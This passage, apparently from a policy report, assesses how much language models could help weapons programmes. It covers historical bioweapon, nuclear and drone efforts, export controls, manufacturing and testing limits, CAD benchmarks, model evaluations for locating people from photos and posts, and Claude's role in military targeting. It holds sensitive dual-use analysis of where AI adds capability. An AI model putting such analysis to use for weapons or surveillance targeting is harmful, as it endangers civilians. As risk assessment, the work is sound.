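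Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses organisation. Expertise belongs to people, and a programme benefits from it only if those people can work together and learn from one another. In an article with the same title as the book, she argues that management, structure and the social environment can advance a programme or block it, and that they constrained small programmes, such as South Africa's, just as they did large ones. Secrecy protects a programme but reduces its skill, because it restricts who may talk to whom. A language model could plausibly loosen this constraint, since a scientist who can't consult colleagues could consult the model instead. This would leave a record on a company's servers if the model was the company's, but not if it was open-weight.

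The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Pandora Report's *GMU Biodefense Published* quotes a New Scientist review that describes failures as the main feature of the five principal programmes, despite billions of dollars in spending. But "failure" here means falling short of ambitious goals, and both the American and the Soviet programmes did produce usable weapons. In its review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the Arms Control Association cautions that much of what is known about these programmes emerged only after 1991. The former scientists she interviewed may also remember their managers' mistakes more readily than their own.

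The political scientist Jacques Hymans reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). States that started programmes before about 1970 generally got the bomb quickly. Those that started later took much longer, and most failed, even though nuclear knowledge and equipment had become easier to get. Hymans blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists, rewarded loyalty over competence and destroyed the professional culture that such projects need. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is one of his main examples.

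Results got worse even as information improved, which counts against the view that information is the bottleneck. This doesn't prove that management was to blame, because export controls and inspections also became stricter after 1970, and many of the later starters had less industry to build on. Still, Hymans's argument suggests that a language model could do only so much for a badly run state. The model might give good advice, but a frightened engineer would still have to pass it on to a leader who didn't want to hear it.

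### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo allows a rare comparison because it pursued chemical and biological weapons in the same years, with the same leaders and the same money. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the biological effort the most extensive by any non-state group yet discovered, and concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. Such a run of failures is what one would expect if every attempt had the same fault.

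Danzig, Sageman and colleagues wrote the main study of why the two efforts differed, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their research included long interviews with key members of the cult, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*).

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, attributes the difference largely to the technologies. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". If he is right, written knowledge helps more in chemistry than in biology, and a language model should too. But his point about recipes applies only to people with appropriate training, which Aum's chemist had.

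Another explanation is that the people differed. The cult's chief chemist had a postgraduate degree in a relevant branch of chemistry. Its lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology, but much of his work for the cult involved bacteria. With a different recruit, the biological programme might have gone further. Materials are another possible explanation. Scientists who later analysed samples from one of the cult's anthrax releases found that the bacteria belonged to a harmless type used in vaccines, so greater laboratory skill would not have made that attack deadly.

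Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failures to how programmes were organised, and she finds the same constraints in Aum as in much larger programmes. Bad management can't easily explain the gap between Aum's chemical and biological programmes, because both were under the same guru and equally secret. It may help to explain why even the chemical programme fell far short of the cult's plans, and why the subway attack relied on a hurried, impure batch.

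One organisation's experience isn't enough to establish which of these explanations matters most, and they may all be partly true. None of them treats a lack of published information as a major obstacle. Aum had money, university-trained scientists and access to the literature. A language model might have improved the cult's judgement, for instance by identifying an unsuitable material before members spent months on it. That possibility is worth taking seriously, although the cult's leaders tended not to listen to advice.

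### Workshops and drones

Islamic State made conventional weapons in bulk, which required neither fissile material nor living cultures. In late 2016, investigators from Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, visited the group's workshops around Mosul in Iraq. The group had been making mortar rounds and rockets to standard dimensions, with quality checks and a steady supply of materials that its buyers obtained from abroad. The basic knowledge behind such munitions is decades old. Controlling a large city gave Islamic State machine shops, skilled workers and time, which most armed groups don't have.

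Islamic State relied heavily on the consumer market for its drones, buying hobby aircraft and adapting them to drop small munitions. Internal papers from Mosul, which the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published in 2017, include purchase lists and standard forms for reporting on each flight. These records suggest that the group could learn from its missions. Most groups did less. *Drone usage by militant groups*, a comparison from 2018, found that groups' use of drones depends heavily on the setting of the conflict, their aims and their capacity to adopt the technology.

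Gilli and Gilli (2016) argued in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* that even states would struggle with drone warfare. They distinguished between making a good aircraft and using it. A drone in combat depends on a costly and complex supporting system, and on people experienced in coordinating many advanced machines. They therefore thought drones were unlikely to promote conflict between countries or shift military power among them. Their longer journal article, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), calls concerns about the spread of drone warfare "significantly exaggerated". In an early abstract, reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2014), they went further and claimed that major obstacles would remain even if advanced components were cheap and easy to get. The two were still sceptical in spring 2022, when *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues,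 2022) appeared.

The war in Ukraine has since come close to testing the claim about cheap components. Volunteers and small firms there have built huge numbers of drones from commercial parts. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. This is hard to reconcile with the industrial half of Gilli and Gilli's thesis, at least for small, disposable aircraft. But they were writing mainly about advanced military machines, which remain difficult to make.

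The organisational half has held up better. Watling and Reynolds also estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets. The rate depended partly on the pilot's skill. The successful drones needed trained crews, somebody to find the targets, and engineers who kept changing the design as the enemy's jamming improved. Ukraine is a state with many engineers and substantial foreign help, so its success is weak evidence about what a small group could do. For this one class of weapon, cheap parts seem to have moved the bottleneck from building the aircraft towards finding and hitting targets.

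The table gives a rough reading of the main cases. Several entries are contested, especially wherever skill and materials were both short.

| Programme | What was scarce | What was not |
|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment, 1964–67 | Fissile material and manufacture, which the organisers left out | Open literature, able physicists, computing |
| Soviet copy of the American bomb | Plutonium, and engineering skill that the stolen documents didn't convey | Design information, good physicists, political backing |
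| Livermore's first tests | Experience of building weapons | Written knowledge |
| Pakistan after 1982 | People who had built a bomb before | Reportedly, blueprints and uranium for two bombs |
| Iraq before 1991 | Fissile material, skill with the equipment, good management | Money and purchased equipment |
| American and Soviet biological programmes | Specialised skill, and ways of sharing it under secrecy | Money |
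| Aum Shinrikyo, chemical | Reliable production on a large scale | Money, a trained chemist, published chemistry |
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological | Hands-on skill, a dangerous strain | Money, published science, persistence |
| Islamic State's workshops and drones | Advanced weapons | Old designs, machine shops, hobby drones |
| Ukraine's small drones | Trained crews, ways to find targets and resist jamming | Basic designs, cheap parts |

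## How hard are the parts, the mechanical engineering and the manufacture?

How hard a weapon is to build depends mostly on its class. A hobbyist can build a motorised gun mount in a workshop, while a long-range missile needs engines and materials that few factories make. The table gives a rough comparison, in which "energetic materials" means explosives and propellants.

| Class of project | What is fairly easy to get | What is scarce |
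|---|---|---|
| Improvised turret | Hobby motors, cameras and electronics | Little, apart from the gun where the law restricts guns |
| Small drone | A complete aircraft, or the parts for one | Energetic materials; for large numbers, also components and trained crews |
| Short-range rocket | Metalwork, old designs | Energetic materials of consistent quality |
| Long-range guided missile | Basic theory | Propulsion, precision sensors, special materials, room to test |
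| Nuclear weapon | Basic design knowledge | Fissile material |
| Chemical weapon | Published chemistry | Restricted ingredients, safe production in quantity |
| Biological weapon | Published science | A dangerous strain, hands-on skill |

A language model could probably make the most difference with small drones, because a builder can buy a working aircraft and the remaining work is mainly software and targeting. It can add little to a turret that is already easy to build, or to a nuclear programme that lacks fissile material.

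### What states try to withhold

Export controls are useful evidence about scarcity because some of the governments that write the lists have built missiles. Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 1993 they extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. It had 35 members in February 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. According to the MTCR's website, members exercise restraint in transferring anything on a shared list and judge each transfer case by case.

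The strictest rules apply to Category I, which includes complete missiles and drones above a certain size and range. Category II covers propulsion and propellant components, launch equipment and other parts. Under an older handbook, whose introduction the Federation of American Scientists hosts, members must treat Category I exports with "a strong presumption of denial" and may not transfer any facilities specially designed to produce Category I items. The founders presumably thought manufacturing capacity was more dangerous than the missiles themselves because a factory can keep producing them.

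The Wassenaar Arrangement, a separate agreement among about forty states, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its list includes categories for special materials, materials processing, electronics, sensors, navigation and propulsion. Together, the two lists suggest that advanced weapons depend on good engines, precise sensors, energetic materials and unusual structural materials, and on the machines that make them.

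However, governments tend to list what they can hope to stop, and customs officers can stop hardware more easily than knowledge. Both lists also include software and technical knowledge, so the drafters evidently didn't think hardware was the whole problem. The MTCR's founders also had large missiles in mind, so their choices are poor evidence about small armed drones built from the same parts as camera drones.

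### What the Houthis import

An armed group's purchases are more direct evidence. The Houthis control Yemen's capital and much of the north, and collect taxes there. They have fired missiles and drones at Israel and at ships in the Red Sea despite a UN arms embargo. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2022), which monitors the embargo, found that the Houthis assembled most types of their drones and short-range rockets in their own territory. They used local materials where they could and bought engines and electronics abroad through intermediaries.

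The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) describes a year of seizures that included drone engines, control electronics, sensors, structural materials, explosives, missile components and complete drones. In June 2025 Yemeni government forces captured a shipment of more than 750 tons of ammunition and hardware, including advanced missiles that resembled Iranian ones. So the Houthis seem to build their simpler weapons around imported parts and to receive at least some of their advanced weapons ready-made.

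This evidence has gaps. The Panel had no arms expert that year, and it hadn't yet inspected the June shipment when it wrote. Seizures also give a skewed picture of imports because they leave out shipments that got through. The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis Attack Capabilities* explains that seizures rose mainly because air strikes damaged a Houthi-held port and ships went to government-held Aden instead.

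Armed groups also get technical knowledge from people and from the hardware they receive. The June shipment contained manuals in Farsi. An informant told the Panel that two Houthi military engineers had gone to Somalia to train the armed group Al-Shabaab in adapting drones and maintaining weapons. If this is true, the Houthis still consider teaching in person worth a dangerous journey. Air strikes have killed some of the Houthis' technical experts, but the group can still launch missiles and drones.

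The Houthis' dependence on foreign parts doesn't show that parts are their bottleneck, because the part whose loss would stop a project isn't necessarily the one whose improvement would help it most. The Houthis could hardly build their drones without foreign engines, but they evidently get enough of them. In July 2025 their leader claimed more than 1,679 attacks by missile, drone and boat since November 2023. Better guidance might well help a group with a steady supply of engines more than better access to engines would. The seizures are therefore better evidence of where an embargo could hurt the group than of how much a language model could help it.

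Russia has also depended on imported parts without running out of them. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes attack drones that Russia produced under sanctions, using smuggled Western electronics and with limited access to advanced manufacturing. Russia claimed that 77.7% of them hit their targets. It has an interest in overstating that figure, but it was still using the drones in early 2026.

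### One device or thousands

Someone who needs one working device can build several and keep the best, or file a badly fitting part by hand, but an army that needs thousands can't work this way. Suppose, as an invented example, that a device has 50 components and each has a 99% chance of being sound. About 61% of the devices then work (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). A person who builds three has a 94% chance of getting at least one that works, while a factory that builds 10,000 gets almost 4,000 duds and has to find them. Raising each component to 99.9% would make 95% of the devices work, but this takes careful inspection and a steady supply of good parts.

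These figures assume that faults are independent. If the design itself is wrong, all three of the individual's devices fail, and a language model might help with this problem.

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, asks why even a rich state struggles to field autonomous drones in large numbers. He served as a US Army aviation officer and wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups:

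- technical problems, such as recognising objects in smoke or rain
- resistance to change within the military
- bureaucracy
- politics
- industrial capacity
- testing and evaluation
- integration, which includes training, logistics and fitting the drones into existing units
- human oversight of missions

Most of these obstacles are institutional. Steckler expects that a total war would remove many of those, but that some technical and industrial problems would take time to solve even with abundant money.

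The first industrial problem is getting parts. Chinese drones make up 90% of the American commercial market, and the United States relies on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Washington limits the use of Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer claimed that this makes building drones in America "literally 100 times more expensive". That figure sounds exaggerated, though wages alone make a large difference. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. War on the Rocks reports an estimate that Ukraine is aiming to build more than seven million one-way attack drones in 2026.

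AI is even making some parts harder to get. According to Steckler, companies that build unmanned ships have to compete for engines with the builders of AI data centres, who buy the same engines in bulk for their generators.

In 2023 the Pentagon started the Replicator Initiative, which was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were of one type, which costs about $100,000 each, whereas most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Steckler partly blames weak industry, but two officials from the programme told him that bureaucracy was a key reason for the shortfall.

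A much smaller company did better. It may have had as few as fifteen employees when it won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and less than a year later its LUCAS attack drone, reverse-engineered from an Iranian drone, was flying in combat. This is good evidence that a few capable people can quickly turn an existing design into a working weapon, but weaker evidence about mass production, since the company's capacity remains unclear, according to Steckler.

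Many of these American difficulties don't apply to armed groups. A group that doesn't care where its batteries come from can ignore the limits on Chinese parts and needs no approval from Congress. If it wants twenty drones, it may be able to buy them. It faces the industrial barrier when it wants thousands, and by then it probably controls territory or has a state sponsor.

### Why testing takes so long

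Real parts never match their drawings exactly, so engineers specify a tolerance, the error they will accept in each dimension. If ten parts sit end to end and each may be up to 0.1 mm too long or too short, the stack could be off by as much as 1 mm. Random errors partly cancel, so the total error will usually stay within about 0.3 mm, but even that may jam a moving part or misalign a sensor.

Vibration is harder to predict. An object shaken near one of its natural frequencies moves far more than the size of the force would suggest, which can loosen joints or spoil sensor readings. To simulate this, engineers need to know how stiff each joint is and how quickly it absorbs motion, which they often find out by shaking the finished object. If these values are wrong, the simulation gives a wrong answer that looks as precise as a correct one.

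Anthropic tested its models' guidance software only in simulation and concedes that for engineering that has to work on a battlefield, "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware".

Hobby rocketry gives a small, harmless example of what simulation can miss. In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) had a language model operate standard design and flight-simulation programs. They 3D-printed the resulting parts, fitted commercial motors and flew four rockets in May 2026. All four launched stably, but the two that carried altimeters reached about 80% and 84% of the predicted height.

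Only two of the four rockets came back fit to fly again. On one of the others, the charge that releases the parachute fired about four seconds late, and the force of the opening parachute split the body. The last rocket hit the ground at high speed and buried itself about four metres deep because its parachute section didn't separate. The simulations had predicted neither failure. Some of the printed bodies had cracked before launch, and the builders had filled the cracks by hand.

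One of the rockets was the 38th version of its design. Revising a design 38 times on a computer is quick, but one body section of another rocket took four days to print, and the flights needed a launch site, supervision and decent weather. Language models can speed up the redesign between tests, but they can't do much about printing time or the weather.

Four flights are also too few to establish reliability. A method that produced unstable rockets half the time would still achieve four stable launches in a row one time in sixteen. To be 95% confident that a device works at least 95% of the time, engineers who rely on tests alone need 59 successes in a row. Better software makes each success more likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. Attackers who accept a 50% chance of success can do far less testing, which is one reason a professional army's standards are a poor guide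 to what a terrorist needs.

Professional programmes can spend years on testing. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 15% of the development cost of guided weapons. An unmanned helicopter for the US Navy made its first flight a year after the contract, but didn't get clearance for operations until six years later. An American missile-defence system began tests in 1995 and entered service in 2008. Its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and quality control had caused the early failures.

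Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. In effect, much of the testing now happens at the front. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. This works because the drones are cheap and Ukraine launches about 9,000 a day, so it learns which ones fail much faster than a group with six drones could.

### Language models as mechanical engineers

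Mechanical engineers draw parts in computer-aided design (CAD) programs and check them with simulations. A language model can use both tools by writing code, so researchers can measure how well it does this part of the job without a workshop.

In early 2025, language models had a lot of engineering knowledge but were bad at using their own results to improve a design. Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, had several of them design hobby rockets in a simulator and scored the designs on height, strength, drift, cost and landing speed. Most of the models' first designs beat the 44 points scored by the first attempt of a human expert, an experienced university rocketry competitor. The expert reached 76.6 by the fifth round, while the best model levelled off at 75.7, even with thirty rounds. On a harder task that rewarded landing near a chosen point, the best model finished about 20 points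 behind the expert.

Simonds then trained a much smaller model through trial and error in the simulator, and it outperformed the expert. Such training teaches a model what the simulator rewards, including any mistakes in the simulator, and nobody built the rockets to check the results.

Newer models are better at using simulation results. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), a general-purpose model redesigned a stent, the small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. The design had more than a thousand adjustable values, and the model could run only fifteen simulations. A standard industrial optimiser improved the stent by 10% before getting stuck when it started from the original design, and by 20% when it started from the model's redesign. A control run with shuffled results indicated that the model's later changes came from the simulation results and not just from prior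 knowledge. The study covers only one part, but it suggests that the early-2025 weakness was not permanent.

Language models still have difficulty drawing parts accurately. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,745 tasks involving real industrial parts, plus 25 assemblies. For the parts, the share of code that ran ranged from 57% to 81% across six frontier-scale models. The resulting shapes were scored by dividing the volume they shared with the correct shapes by the total volume the two covered together, so a perfect match scores 1. The models' averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.54.

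A cube would score 0.54 against an identical cube shifted sideways by 30% of its width. The averages may well include both excellent parts and useless ones, but even so, a machinist would have to check every drawing before cutting metal. A similar measure for surfaces, which matter for whether parts fit together, gave only 0.11 to 0.22.

Physical errors in a simulation are harder to notice than code that doesn't run. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested whether models could build correct simulations of mechanical systems. On average, the eight best open-weight models produced nothing the simulation program could solve in 9.9% of tasks. In another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained physical errors that were hard to detect, so nearly one in five of the simulations that ran was wrong. An experienced engineer has some chance of noticing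 such errors, but a novice may not find out until the hardware breaks. A language model will therefore probably help experts more reliably than novices in mechanical work.

Most of these benchmarks also cover only part of the job. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) has 100 design tasks, but they don't test how parts fit together, how they bear stress or whether a factory could make them. *CADEngBench* (2026) adds stress simulations and checks on moving joints to find where a plausible drawing fails as engineering. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) requires complete mechanisms, from clamps to alarm clocks, that work in a physics simulation. These tests are a better guide to engineering ability than whether the code runs, but they don't replace a physical test.

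Smaller open-weight models, which are easier to run privately, seem much weaker at this kind of work. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested how well models build simulations of engineering systems, and two of these smaller models scored close to zero in most of the ten fields. Larger models did better, but their results varied by field. GPT-5.5, for example, was relatively good at heat, fluids and robotics, and worse at communications, power electronics and control.

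The hobby rockets are the closest thing to a test of the whole process, and they needed considerable human help. Pak and colleagues designed some of the parts themselves, prepared the files for printing and assembled everything. The rocket that performed best also had the most human involvement. Pak and colleagues report that the system saved a lot of time, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group without a language model, so it is unknown how much the language model helped.

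### Are machines loosening the physical limit?

The best evidence on manufacture concerns 3D printing. Pak and colleagues used it to make rocket bodies from computer files with little traditional workshop skill, so it could extend what a language model's user can make. But they still had to buy the motors, and American hobby associations require certification before anyone can buy motors of that size. Printing reduced the work of building the structure but didn't make propulsion or electronics easier to get.

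War on the Rocks counted about 36 American companies working on 3D printing for drones, and noted that the Pentagon is experimenting with it because printed drones are easier to repair and modify. Those advantages don't establish that printing is a good way to make drones by the thousand. If a part takes four days to print, making a thousand a week requires almost 600 printers running continuously. Cheap printers make this conceivable, but somebody still has to supply and maintain them and deal with the cracked parts.

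Contract manufacture could matter more. A builder without machines can pay a company to make parts from a drawing, and so get skilled workers and inspection as well as equipment. A language model could help with the drawings and the correspondence, and people building weapons have already used Claude for procurement work. The drawings would still have to be correct, and the company's staff might recognise what they were making. There is very little public evidence on how often weapons projects use such companies, so any estimate of the effect is mostly guesswork.

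Automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments from written instructions, are more relevant to chemistry and biology. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle to biological weapons, a machine that supplies the skill, as DNA-copying machines already do, could help a group more than a model that only explains the procedure. But a laboratory that handles routine procedures well may not handle unpredictable ones, and its operators can refuse customers. It's too early to say that such laboratories have made weapons easier to produce.

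General-purpose robots that could work in an ordinary workshop would be a much bigger change. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, staff worked with or without Claude to program a robot dog that somebody else had built. Driverless cars suggest that progress in unfamiliar surroundings will be slow. Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data, yet Steckler notes that it still relies on remote staff to help its cars through difficult situations.

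Anthropic leaves open whether AI can help groups overcome shortages of materials and equipment, and calls this a critical question for future research. Design benchmarks can't measure this. A better test would be to give teams the same workshop and budget, let only some of them use a language model, and count how many harmless machines each team gets working.

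## How hard are sensing and targeting, and can a language model do them?

How hard a target is to find depends mostly on the traces it leaves. Someone who posts online every day leaves text and photographs that a language model can analyse without time pressure. A camouflaged vehicle leaves few traces, so somebody has to get a sensor near it before any software can help. A drone approaching a target has to recognise it using a small onboard computer while the enemy jams the drone's radio link.

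### Finding people from what they post

The intelligence half of Anthropic's September 2026 evaluations measured how well models could work out which online accounts belong to the same person, where someone took a photograph, and where the writer of some posts lives.

For the first task, Anthropic used a model to generate the posts of two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata, across four platforms. This gave 200 test problems at three levels of difficulty. The models had to link each person's accounts and then sort the people by how much they would interest an investigator. Anthropic scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed links that are right) with recall (the share of real links that the model finds). For example, if a model proposes ten links and eight are right, but the data contains sixteen real links, its precision is 80%, its recall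 is 50% and its F1 is 0.62.

Claude Mythos Preview came first in both linking and sorting. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, linked accounts about as well as the best models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind when the data was noisier and the fictional people were more careful.

A typical task contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read them, while Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. But no analyst did the tasks, so a human might have found more, despite being slower. Anthropic admits that the artificial posts were repetitive and unnatural. The repetition may have made accounts easier to link. Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models, not a measure of how well they would do on real people.

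The other two tests used real data. In the photograph test, Anthropic showed the models 6,000 pictures from a public Flickr collection and let them use only what they could see in the image and what they had learned in training. In the post test, it gave the models a restricted search tool and asked them to locate the homes of 1,697 users, using a week of each user's tweets from a 2010 collection.

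| | Photographs: median error | Photographs: within 1 km | Posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |
| Top human players (different images) | 151 km | not given | not tested |
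| Always guessing New York | not tested | not tested | 727 km |

The human figure describes the top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing locations from street-level imagery. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at placing outdoor photographs. The comparison is loose, though the conclusion may be right. The players had the advantage of being able to move around in the scene, while the models got one still picture. But the models were tested on photographs people had chosen to take, and people tend to photograph places worth photographing, which are probably easier to recognise than a random stretch of road. Anthropic had also removed the pictures that nobody could place, such as close-ups.

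A median error of 37 km means that half the guesses were further off. Even the best model missed by more than a kilometre on three photographs out of four. Such guesses often identify the right region or city, but they are far too inaccurate for aiming a weapon.

The posts gave similar results. A circle with a radius of 20 km covers more than 1,200 square kilometres, which could be an entire city. At least one of six models placed 135 of the users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Of these, 95 had more or less given their location away, for instance by naming a student residence or a street. The models placed another 17 from subtler clues such as slang, local sports teams and transit lines. Anthropic regards the remaining 23 as mostly lucky guesses. Without them, the models located about 7% of all the users by inference.

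Anthropic thinks the models would do better with unrestricted web search and more chances to build a profile. This is plausible, though extra research can also mislead them. In one case, two models found a surname in a memorial post and searched family records. They identified the family's metropolitan area but placed the user about 90 km from home.

The tests provide much less evidence about battlefield targeting, because vehicles, unlike homes, move. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests mostly resemble finding people in large cities for further monitoring, and leaves near-real-time location in less populated places to future research.

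It didn't measure uplift either. That would require comparing the model with a practised human investigator and with reverse image search, which the photograph test ruled out. The tests therefore support the claim that models save labour more strongly than the claim that they add new abilities. A skilled analyst could probably do much of this work, but not for thousands of people at a time.

People already use language models to research targets. National Herald's *Iran-linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* reports that one account used Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" on American naval forces from public sources. Anthropic couldn't tell whether any Iranian operation used the handbooks.

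### Language models in Maven

A large military often has more data than its analysts can read. The US military handles this with Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield.

Maven now contains language models, but it is not one itself. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists "computer-vision detections" and "generative AI" as separate functions. Computer vision picks out objects in images, and the military used it in Maven for years before adding models such as Claude. A source familiar with the system told CBS News that Claude was mainly used to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports, and that humans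 still ran the targeting process.

The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, as saying that the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after adding Claude.

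If these figures are right, Claude made target processing five times faster. But 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, and even the opening day needed no more than the 1,000 that computer vision had already made possible. On average, then, the supply of processed targets did not limit the number of strikes. Claude may still have let a smaller staff do the same work, or given people more time to check it, but the official's figures don't show whether either happened. "Processing" a target may also include looking at it and rejecting it.

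Most of the other evidence is about use. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Defense Department users consumed 20 billion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This shows heavy use but not benefit. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users. He is responsible for the programme, so he is not a neutral judge.

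Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that a campaign of this speed and size would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. This seems too strong. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes the American commander as calling the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, so American forces managed roughly half as much without Maven, and other things besides AI have changed since. None of these accounts measures uplift, because none compares the same staff with and without a language model.

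The speed didn't win the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region almost nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This suggests that a shortage of targets wasn't what kept the United States from achieving its aims. It doesn't mean that the analysis was poor.

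There are also doubts about accuracy. On the first day, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Bloomberg later reported that outdated imagery, flawed intelligence and too much reliance on AI had played a part, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It isn't clear from the public evidence whether a language model had any role in choosing the target. But a language model's summary will be out of date if the information it summarises is, however quickly the model produces it.

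Kane and Chaudhry (2026) worry in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates will lead operators to trust a model too much. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that the system had reduced civilian harm and reported that harm had increased. That version of Maven relied on computer vision, so the findings are evidence about automated targeting in general and not about language models.

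Russia reportedly divides the work in the same way. A thinly sourced Asia Times commentary describes a Russian command system in which a small vision model searches images and adapted open-weight language models process written reports.

An armed group could run the same open-weight models, but it would have far less data to give them. It has no satellites and few radars, though it can buy some commercial imagery and fly its own small drones. Sensing is therefore more likely than analysis to be its bottleneck, except against targets that appear in public sources.

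### Recognising a target from the air

Once a weapon is in the air, the analysis has to happen on board or over a radio link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a Ukrainian drone that steers itself over the last 500 metres. The pilot flew the drone, which carried no explosive, towards a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car on his screen and let go of the control stick once the drone had locked on, and the drone flew itself to the car.

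Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes the drone, told NPR that its AI is "very different" from the kind that powers Claude in data centres. The drone uses a small vision model, a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise a few kinds of object, such as tanks and light armoured vehicles. Such a network does little more than mark where an object appears in the picture, so it can be thousands of times smaller than a large language model, but it can't read a report or explain its choice.

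Drones use these small models partly because they are fast. For example, a drone flying at 20 metres per second with a camera that takes ten pictures a second moves two metres between pictures. If a model takes two seconds to produce an answer, the drone flies 40 metres in that time, and the target may move too. A slow model could still choose between targets at the start of an approach, but it couldn't steer the drone.

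Memory is another limit. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte, far more than a cheap onboard computer can hold. CSET's *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that chips designed for onboard use do orders of magnitude fewer calculations than those in data centres. More powerful chips need bigger batteries, which small drones can't lift. These limits affect even small vision models. Steckler reports that the best ones available for onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

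A drone could send its pictures to a model in a data centre instead of carrying the model on board, but the enemy could jam the connection. Drone makers want autonomy largely because jamming keeps cutting the links between pilots and their drones, so a drone that depends on a remote model loses much of the benefit.

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a November 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, finds that general-purpose models can't yet match human drone operators. Small models are fast enough but can't handle complex decisions, while large models can make such decisions but are too slow for many tasks and haven't proved reliable in changing conditions.

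GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's frontier models won't fit on board most drones for at least one to three years, assuming that current hardware limits hold and models keep getting more efficient at the current rate. The estimate covers only when drones could carry such a model. To be useful in combat, the model would also have to respond faster and be better at flying and fighting. GovAI expects militaries to start with a few large, expensive aircraft and with computing power outside the drone, and it advises the United States to keep training large numbers of pilots for the foreseeable future. Steckler reaches similar conclusions, but he works at GovAI, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

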